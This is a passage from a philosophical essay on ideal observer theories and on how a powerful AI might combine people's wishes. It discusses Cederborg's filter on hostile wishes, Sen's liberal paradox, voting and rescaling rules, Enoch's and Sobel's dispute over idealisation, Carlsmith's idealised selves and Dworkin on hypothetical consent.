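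The filter makes a large difference in the case of punishment. Hale doesn't approve of the bare cell and it does him no good, so Boris's wish doesn't count, even if most of humankind shares it after reflection. People could still have dangerous criminals locked up, because each person's wish for her own safety is about herself. But nobody could have anyone punished just because he deserved it. Ada would welcome this result, but it would seem to Boris that the programmers had settled an old moral dispute by excluding one side's views.

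Other wishes affect many people at once. Suppose that 99 villagers want the whole village to keep clearing the drains above the mosaic, and Tom wants to rest. It is unclear whether their wish is about Tom, since it doesn't mention him and they have no interest in what he does beyond his share of the work. If a wish is about Tom only when it mentions him, the villagers' wish counts, but fanatics could then also get around the filter by wishing for a world in which heresy leads to suffering. If a wish is instead about everybody whom its fulfilment would affect, almost every wish about public matters is about almost everyone. A wish to move a road would then count only if it were kind or welcome to each person who uses the road.

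A workable rule must fall between these extremes. One possible test is whether the 99 would still want Tom to work if the drains could clear themselves. They wouldn't, so their wish concerns the mosaic, whereas the fanatics would still want the heretics to suffer however the world was arranged. This distinguishes the two cases, but it doesn't help Tom, who still has to clear drains for something that does him no good.

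The filter also protects only the people whose wishes the AI combines. If these are all living humans, the filter doesn't block a wish to create artificial people and hurt them, unless the wish is really to hurt a human who cares about them.

### Two neighbours and one book

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen identified a drawback of giving people control over their own affairs. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. A prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his less inhibited neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would like to read it, but would prefer that the prude had to.

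| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The neighbour reads it |
| The neighbour | The prude reads it | The neighbour reads it | Nobody reads it |

What a person reads seems to be his own business. So the prude should decide whether he or nobody reads the book, and it is better that nobody does. The neighbour should likewise decide whether he or nobody reads it, and it is better that he does. The neighbour's reading it is therefore better than nobody's reading it, which is better than the prude's reading it. But both men would rather that the prude read it than the neighbour. If an outcome is better whenever everyone prefers it, the ranking is circular.

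Sen proved that this can happen under any rule for ranking outcomes that accepts every possible set of preferences, follows unanimous preferences and lets at least two people each decide at least one personal matter. Philosophers call the result the *liberal paradox*.

If the prude acts from disgust and the neighbour from mischief, Cederborg's filter ignores what each wants the other to read. The neighbour then gets the book, because he wants to read it and the prude doesn't. This removes the circle, but both men would prefer that the prude read it instead. The second half of Cederborg's rule allows this if each approves of the AI counting the other's wish. Allan Gibbard made a similar proposal in 1974, when he argued that people should be able to waive rights of this kind.

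In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick replied to Sen that rights remove some options from the public's choice and leave the public to rank the rest, rather than ranking outcomes themselves. An AI could apply this by letting each person settle her own private matters and combining people's wishes only about what is left. It wouldn't need to examine anyone's motives, but someone would still have to decide which matters are private.

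Sen thought his result counted against always following unanimous preferences. If he was right, an idealised judge who gives people what they all prefer can still go wrong, because those preferences may depend on how they want each other to live.

### Other ways of combining wishes

Changing the bargaining rule might make the filter unnecessary. Yudkowsky writes in his note that Cederborg's argument is more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. An obvious alternative is for the AI to do nothing unless the delegates reach a deal. The fanatics could then refuse to cooperate, but they couldn't threaten anyone with hell. If every delegate had a veto, they could still hold out for a large share of the benefits.

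Another suggestion is to keep the random draw but let delegates vote only for *Pareto improvements*, changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off. This rules out the maximum punishment. Cederborg objects that it also rules out everything else, because with billions of people affected, a powerful AI will make someone worse off whatever it does, even if it does nothing. This objection is too strong if outcomes are compared with the AI doing nothing, because doing nothing then makes nobody worse off. But the delegates may have few other options. If "worse off" means getting less of what one wants, a fanatic is worse off whenever a heretic flourishes, so he could block a cure for cancer because it would help heretics. If it means having lower welfare, his objection may not matter, but the rule then requires an account of welfare, as the filter does.

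Dropping the random draw would return power to the majority. Cederborg imagines that 51 per cent of people agree about everything and think it would be sort of nice if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. Any rule that always picks an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote would give this majority what it wants. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared would give up the idea to avoid a civil war, but a sufficiently powerful AI could hurt the minority at no risk to the majority.

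An AI could also add up the strengths of everybody's preferences, but it would need a common scale, and a scale can be exploited. Some philosophers rescale each person's utilities so that all have the same *variance*, a measure of how spread out the numbers are. Cederborg describes Bob, who gives the maximum score to exactly one option and the minimum to all the others. If there are a million options, rescaling to a variance of 1 puts Bob's favourite about 1,000 units above everything else. For an ordinary person who likes half of the options equally and dislikes the other half equally, the gap is only 2 units. Bob can therefore outvote almost 500 such people, and since an AI would have vastly more than a million options, he might outvote billions. This is a problem with that particular scale. Harsanyi's average would avoid it if people's real gains and losses were comparable, but it would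 still need to exclude sadism, as Harsanyi did.

### Whether the filter takes sides

Coherent extrapolated volition was supposed to spare programmers from building their own moral views into the AI. A filter that keeps kind wishes and removes hostile ones seems to bring those views back, since the programmers decide in advance which wishes count.

Dworkin answered a similar charge in a 1981 essay. He imagined people who love a woman called Sarah and want everyone to count her preferences twice. A utilitarian who satisfied them would give Sarah more than an equal share of influence, which contradicts the equality that was the utilitarian's reason for counting preferences. Similarly, someone who builds the AI because everybody deserves an equal say can refuse to count the wish that heretics should have no say, without adding a new moral principle. This is a good reason to ignore wishes about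 whose wishes should matter, but it applies less clearly to Boris, who may agree that Hale's wishes count as much as his own and still want Hale to suffer.

Cederborg asks what Steve, an ordinary person with no influence over the project, has reason to support, and argues that Steve should oppose any AI that lets billions of strangers decide what it wants for him. This argument doesn't rely on fairness. Cederborg grants that a man who hates all humans would see nothing wrong with the parliament, and he doesn't claim that its results are objectively bad. His argument may be enough to settle which AI to accept. But while it supports the undisputed point that Hale has a reason to oppose an outcome in which Hale suffers, it doesn't show that such an outcome is no better.

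A defender of unfiltered extrapolation can say that the filter is unnecessary because nobody would want to torment heretics after learning all the facts and hearing every argument. She may be right, but she has to be confident that almost no one is an exception, since a few people who wanted something terrible enough could have a great deal of influence. If she is right, the filter does little harm, because there will be few hostile wishes to remove.

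### Every AI that does what a group wants

In his 2025 post, Cederborg argues that the parliament, the solid majority and Bob's spike share an underlying flaw. In each case, the AI takes its wishes about Steve from billions of people, and Steve has no meaningful influence over which wishes it adopts. Cederborg thinks this influence is necessary, but not sufficient, for such an AI to be safe for Steve, and that no AI that does what a group wants can give it to him.

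His proof uses a man called Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everybody else wants the AI to change him, and each of them feels as strongly about it as he does. They agree about everything else, nobody cares about autonomy as such, and even Dave accepts that the will of the group is to stop the cracking. No AI can both do what the group wants, which requires changing Dave, and give him influence over wishes about himself, which requires leaving him alone.

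Cederborg also compares people in a group to the cells in a body. Suppose Gregg wants an AI to copy his mind onto a computer and then destroy his body. If the AI did this, all his cells would die, but that wouldn't mean it had misunderstood him. A group can likewise want something that is bad for its members.

The comparison exaggerates the danger. A group's will combines its members' wishes, whereas Gregg's cells have no wishes to combine. Most people want good things for themselves and bear strangers no ill will, so Steve has some reason to expect a group's AI to treat him well. Cederborg says Steve has no reason to expect help rather than harm, but infants have no influence over what their parents want for them, and most parents still want them to do well. Steve's lack of influence does leave him unprotected if other people turn out to be hostile. How much that should worry him depends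 on how likely it is and on what the AI could do to him.

The proof about Dave also depends on what counts as the will of a group. Cederborg insists that a group has no will until someone chooses a rule for combining its members' wishes, and that different rules produce very different wills. A rule could give each member control over his own body and follow the group's wishes about everything else, as many countries' constitutions do. Cederborg would say that an AI using this rule no longer does what the group wants. But if a group has no will until someone chooses a rule, it is hard to see why this rule should be disqualified. The AI would leave Dave's knuckles alone whether or not it counts as doing what the group wants.

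## Why actual people should accept a hypothetical judge's verdict

Dave's neighbours can at least tell him that actual people want him to stop cracking his knuckles, whereas nobody actually has an ideal observer's preference. Suppose Nora, a villager in the original story, would rather rest than clear the drains above the mosaic, and a theorist tells her that a fully informed and impartial judge would prefer the mosaic to survive. Nora can believe this and still ask why it should matter to her, since the judge doesn't exist and she neither shares the preference nor gains anything if it is satisfied.

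On the tracking reading, it is easy to explain why Nora should accept the judge's verdict. If unseen mosaics are already valuable, the judge is an expert on their value, and Nora should listen for the same reason she would listen to a surveyor who found water under her house. On the constitutive reading, the mosaics have no value independent of the judge's preference, so the judge can't be an expert on it. The theorist has to explain why an imaginary person's preference, rather than Nora's own, determines which outcome is better.

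### Why idealise at all

The philosopher David Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, turned this difficulty into an argument against nearly every theory on which value depends on how someone would respond under ideal conditions. He allowed, for the sake of argument, that such a theory might give the right answer in every case. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A theorist who counts idealised responses instead of actual ones needs a reason for doing so.
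2. The natural reason for improving a procedure is to make it more reliable. A man who wants to know the time makes sure that his watch has a charged battery.
3. This reason applies only if the truth doesn't depend on the procedure. If the time were simply whatever his watch showed, no reading could be wrong, and he wouldn't need to worry about the battery.
4. On the constitutive reading, the truth about value does depend on the judge's response.
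5. So a constitutive theorist can't give the natural reason for making the judge informed and impartial.
6. No other reason is good enough.
7. So the idealisation is ad hoc.

The sixth premise is the most disputable. Enoch defended it by examining the alternatives. A theorist might say that idealising is justified because it produces the right answers, but in principle many other theories could do the same, so she needs another reason to prefer this one. Or she might point out that people who are unsure whether something is good try to learn more about it and imagine it more fully. Enoch replied that they do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent truth to find.

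He made an exception for theorists who admit that they are revising the ordinary idea of value. Campbell may qualify, since he offers his benevolent observer as part of a concept for people to adopt. Jurjako argues in *Normative Reasons* that some other theorists can justify idealising too. On his view, talk about reasons presupposes only that people can get them wrong. People can also get colours wrong, and they might still be able to even if colours depended on how things look to us.

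### What information can justify

Sobel had earlier raised some of the hardest problems for ideal advisors, but in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) he defends idealising a person's desires. He imagines a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clear her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order. They don't need a prior view about which flavour ought to win. They are only trying to give her an accurate impression of what each flavour is like to eat, which is a fact independent of the test. Her liking then determines which is her favourite.

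If this is right, the sixth premise is false. Sobel argues that someone who wants a thing because she misunderstands it wants it as she imagines it, not as it is. Her informed desires are more truly for their objects, so we have a reason to give them authority without assuming that anything is good independently of desire. He adds that a theorist who wanted to rig the results would be unlikely to choose full information, because it is hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

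Enoch also claimed that the theorists' own starting point favours actual desires, because they wanted a person's good to engage her as she actually is. Sobel replies that people don't feel alienated from a good merely because they didn't know they would like it. Visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and it would be odd for them to refuse to ask because the answer might give them new desires. Enoch wasn't persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey agrees that subjectivism itself requires idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

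Sobel's answer seems right for a person's own desires. He limits his discussion to welfare, though he thinks it extends to reasons for action. But his answer does much less to explain why people should accept an impartial observer's verdict. Suppose Nora learns everything about the mosaic, pictures it vividly, and still prefers to rest. By Sobel's reasoning, she really wants to rest. To get from the informed Nora to Firth's observer, the theorist must also remove her special concern for her own day off. But that concern isn't based on a mistake, since Nora knows whose day it is.

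The observer may also love old and beautiful things in a way that Nora doesn't, even when she is fully informed. If so, telling her that the mosaic matters because this observer would prefer it is like telling the woman in the ice cream test that pistachio is her favourite because another taster preferred it.

So impariality needs a separate defence. One is Hume's argument that people need a shared point of view to talk to each other. This is a good reason for "better" not to mean "better for Nora", but it doesn't explain why the shared point of view should include a taste for mosaics.

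### Who chooses the conditions

Ben-Moshe replies to Enoch that people come to imagine Smith's impartial spectator by correcting the ignorance and bias of the neighbours who praise and blame them. He thinks people's actual approval is already their first assessment of whether conduct is proper. He concludes that the corrected approval constitutes what is proper, and isn't just evidence of it.

A realist will reject that last step, because she thinks the neighbours' approval was only an attempt to detect what was proper. But the account explains why people correct for ignorance and self-interest but not for traits such as height.

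Choosing a judge's traits requires a standard, and people can question that standard. Ben-Moshe calls this the standards-for-standards challenge, and develops it from a dilemma that Geoffrey Sayre-McCord raised about Smith. Suppose Nora asks whether the impartial spectator's responses are a good standard. If the spectator himself answers, the test is trivial, because approval for Smith is a match between feelings, and the spectator's feelings always match themselves. If a second spectator answers, it is unclear why he wasn't the judge from the start, and Nora can ask the same question about him.

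Sayre-McCord suggested instead asking the spectator whether people ought to rely on him when they make moral judgements. The spectator could in principle say no. Ben-Moshe replies that the spectator would still need a standard for answering that question, so the dilemma returns.

Ben-Moshe's own solution is for actual people to reflect on whether they could recognise the best version of their moral selves in the spectator. He thinks they could recognise it in Smith's spectator, who has human feelings and limitations, but not in Firth's omniscient observer. If someone demands a higher standard by which to judge this one, Ben-Moshe borrows Harry Frankfurt's reply that a person who identifies decisively with an ideal has thereby settled the question at every higher level. He also doubts that any higher standard would mean much to human beings.

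This is a sensible place to stop the regress, but it makes the judge's authority depend on actual people. Nora may recognize nothing of her best self in a judge who wants her to clear drains for nobody's benefit. Ben-Moshe would answer that she need only be *able* to accept the judge's authority, by reasoning soundly from motives she already has. He thinks most slaveholders could have reasoned their way to the spectator's view of slavery, even if they chose not to.

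That is plausible for slavery, because a slaveholder who cares about some people's interests only has to stop arbitrarily ignoring other people's. But Nora can extend her concern to every person and animal and still not care about the mosaic.

### Why care what a spectator would feel

In his 1986 lecture *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman asked why an agent should care what a spectator would feel about what she does. This is a different question from Enoch's. Even if there were an excellent reason to define "better" by an observer's preference, Nora could accept the definition and still not care what the observer prefers, just as someone can know what makes clothes elegant without wanting to dress elegantly.

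Ben-Moshe finds an answer in Smith's claim that people want to deserve approval as well as get it. A mother might praise her son for a drawing that his brother made. The boy may enjoy the praise at first, but he will probably come to find it unsatisfying because she has the facts wrong. Later he may notice that she has a personal stake in praising him, and look for someone more impartial. If he continues like this, he will want to be someone an informed and impartial spectator would approve of, even if nobody around him approves.

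Many people do seem to have this desire to deserve approval, and it gives them a reason to care what a spectator thinks of their conduct. But the judge in the mosaic case prefers an outcome, and one can prefer an outcome without thinking badly of people who don't produce it. Someone who loves roses may wish that every house in the street had them without thinking less of the neighbours who grow none. Nora's desire to deserve approval would lead her to the drains only if the spectator would fault her for resting.

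The boy with the drawing also seems to want a judge who can tell whether it is good, which fits the tracking reading better than the constitutive one.

### Choosing which hypothetical selves to heed

A hypothetical judge might have more authority over Nora if the judge were an improved version of her. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was drawn to a general view of this kind, which he calls *idealizing subjectivism*. On this view, something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. But he came to doubt that the idealised self could provide a privileged standard.

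Carlsmith thinks anyone with full information would be very unlike an ordinary human being, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces around intricate patterns of tiny, mirror-like machines. It tells him that this is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that it can't explain the appeal to him as he is now. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he understands, but the galaxy-sized self tells him this would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious that he can't, or it may have gone astray while becoming so well informed.

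To decide between these possibilities, he has to know which process of idealisation is the right one. He considers three ways to choose it:

- *By the information it supplies.* The same information might produce different values if he learned it in a different order. Or suppose that a certain novel contains no falsehoods but turns altruists into egoists. It isn't clear whether an altruist who reads it has gained an insight or suffered a kind of brainwashing.
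- *By his present attitudes.* He could use whatever process he now trusts. But he may be torn between several, and he could be wrong to trust the one he chooses.
- *By his idealised attitudes.* This is circular. It is also too easy to satisfy, because a process that turned him into a lover of paperclips could leave him approving of that process.

These difficulties resemble Ben-Moshe's regress, though here there is only one person's mind to idealise. Carlsmith still thinks idealised selves can be useful. Hardly any of his plausible ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if they disagreed about much else. Where they disagree, he thinks he must partly choose which to treat as advisors. When a friend worried that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend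 could refuse to defer to such a self.

One could object that if people choose which selves to heed, a cruel man can choose to heed a cruel self and never be mistaken. Carlsmith accepts that some choices create a standard rather than conform to one, but admits he hasn't fully worked out how such choices could avoid being arbitrary. This is uncomfortable, but a constitutive theorist who wants to avoid it has to explain what makes one process right for everyone, and full information doesn't seem to be enough.

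If Nora's own improved self has authority over her only when she grants it, it is hard to see how an imaginary stranger could have authority over her without her agreement. A defender of the ideal observer can reply that morality isn't supposed to be optional in this way, since Nora can't make torture acceptable by ignoring the observers who object. That is true, but the victim's agony gives her a reason to stop that doesn't depend on any observer. She has no such reason to preserve the mosaic, because nobody suffers if it crumbles.

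### What people would have agreed to

A theorist might say instead that Nora herself, in ideal conditions, would have agreed to preserve the mosaic. Ronald Dworkin criticised this kind of reasoning in an essay on Rawls, who had asked which principles people would agree to if they didn't know their place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

In one of his examples, he doesn't know on Monday how much his painting is worth, and would have sold it for $100 if anyone had offered. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. A court couldn't fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday.

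Hypothetical agreement isn't binding even when it is informed. This matters because the theorist may object that the Monday sale would have depended on ignorance, whereas an ideal agreement is informed. Suppose the painting is really a worthless copy, and the owner would gladly take $100 for it if he knew. A collector still can't carry it off and leave $100 on the table.

Dworkin thought that hypothetical agreement could at least draw attention to a good reason. Two people are playing cards and find, in the middle of a hand, that the pack is one card short. One refuses to abandon the hand because he knows he is going to win. His opponent says that the first player would have agreed to abandon it if they had discussed the problem beforehand. An agreement he never made can't bind him, but the remark helps to show that abandoning the hand is fair. Nora can likewise ask for the reason behind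 the judge's verdict. In her case, the reason is that the mosaic is old and beautiful, which she already knows.

Hypothetical consent seems easier to defend in emergency medicine than in the villagers' case. Doctors operate on an unconscious patient partly because she would presumably agree, but they also can't ask her, expect her to benefit, and follow her own values as far as they know them. If she were awake and competent and refused, they couldn't operate just because a better-informed version of her would agree. The villagers can answer for themselves, and they don't benefit.

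### If the judge's reasons persuade the villagers

Suppose a historian visits the village and explains who made the mosaic, how they made it and how few similar mosaics survive, without mentioning any judge. Nora asks questions and comes to think that the mosaic ought to survive, though she would still enjoy a day of rest more. She now actually agrees, and she has a motive for clearing the drains. She can explain why she does it by talking about the mosaic, without appealing to what a judge would prefer.

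But Nora still loses a day, as do the villagers who wanted the mosaic preserved from the start. A defender of the beneficiary requirement can therefore say that she is sincerely mistaken about which outcome is better. She can no longer complain, though, that other people expect her to work for reasons that mean nothing to her.

How Nora came to agree also matters. Carlsmith suggests that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. A drug that made Nora love the mosaic could probably have made her love a car park. He recognises that this test isn't enough, because people become attached to their home towns in much the same way, and a manipulative message might work only because of what is in it. The historian at least gave Nora reasons that she could examine and reject. Nobody could give her such reasons for Carlsmith's world of tiny machines. If an idealised judge's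 reasons were equally incomprehensible, the villagers could only defer to them.

Nora's agreement doesn't commit anyone else. If the other 98 villagers also come to want the mosaic preserved and Tom doesn't, he still needs a reason to accept the verdict. Believing that an outcome is better also isn't the same as volunteering to help bring it about. Nora could think it would be better if more people learned a dying language and still decline to learn it.

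### How anyone could know the verdict

Kawall thinks that people can often know what an ideal observer would approve of. They don't need to know that they know, since requiring this would lead to an infinite regress. They can use ordinary methods, such as gathering information and talking to others, who may notice prejudices that people can't see in themselves. Someone who takes care but still lacks a crucial fact may do what an ideal observer would call wrong without deserving blame. People can also do the right thing without thinking about the observer at all, as a father does when he runs into a burning house to save his child.

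These methods should work well for a question like torture, on which informed and admirable people already agree. They are less useful for the mosaic, because Dorothy Day and a devoted conservator of ancient buildings might disagree about it, and it is hard to think of a fact that would lead them to agree. Someone who says the judge prefers the mosaic may only be describing her own taste, which is a serious problem if she has the power to make the villagers work.

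### From a better outcome to an order to dig

Suppose that everyone somehow knows that any ideal observer would prefer the preserved mosaic. To conclude that somebody may force the villagers to preserve it, a theorist would have to establish each of these claims:

1. Any ideal observer would prefer the village that preserves its mosaic.
2. That outcome is better.
3. The villagers have a reason to bring it about.
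4. They ought to bring it about, all things considered.
5. Somebody may make them do it.

On the constitutive reading, the observer's preference makes the outcome better, if the theorist can answer Enoch's objection. But Nora can still ask, as Harman does, what reason this gives her. Even if it gives her some reason, 100 days of labour a year may be too much to ask for a mosaic. Only a consequentialist has to say that the villagers ought to do the work whenever the result, including the burdens it involves, is better overall.

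People often ought to do things that nobody may force them to do, such as thanking a friend or forgiving a brother. Even a consequentialist can't conclude that people may be forced to bring about an outcome just because it is better. The judge compared a village that preserves its mosaic with a village that rests. If guards march the villagers to the drains every year, the result is a third outcome that includes fear and resentment, and the judge might prefer to let the mosaic crumble.

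If the drains also protect ten houses from flooding, the owners have a claim to help. The council could perhaps require the work for their sake, if it could justify this to each person who had to do it. The mosaic has no such claim, and no actual judge will be disappointed if it crumbles.

Governments make people pay for some things that don't benefit them, such as the upkeep of a museum they never visit, but officials defend the tax by pointing to laws and elections, not to an imaginary observer. If the village council heard Nora's objections and then voted fairly to preserve the mosaic, she might have a duty to do her share. That duty would come from the vote, as it would if the council had decided to repaint the village hall. If the council reversed its decision, her duty would end, whatever the judge preferred.
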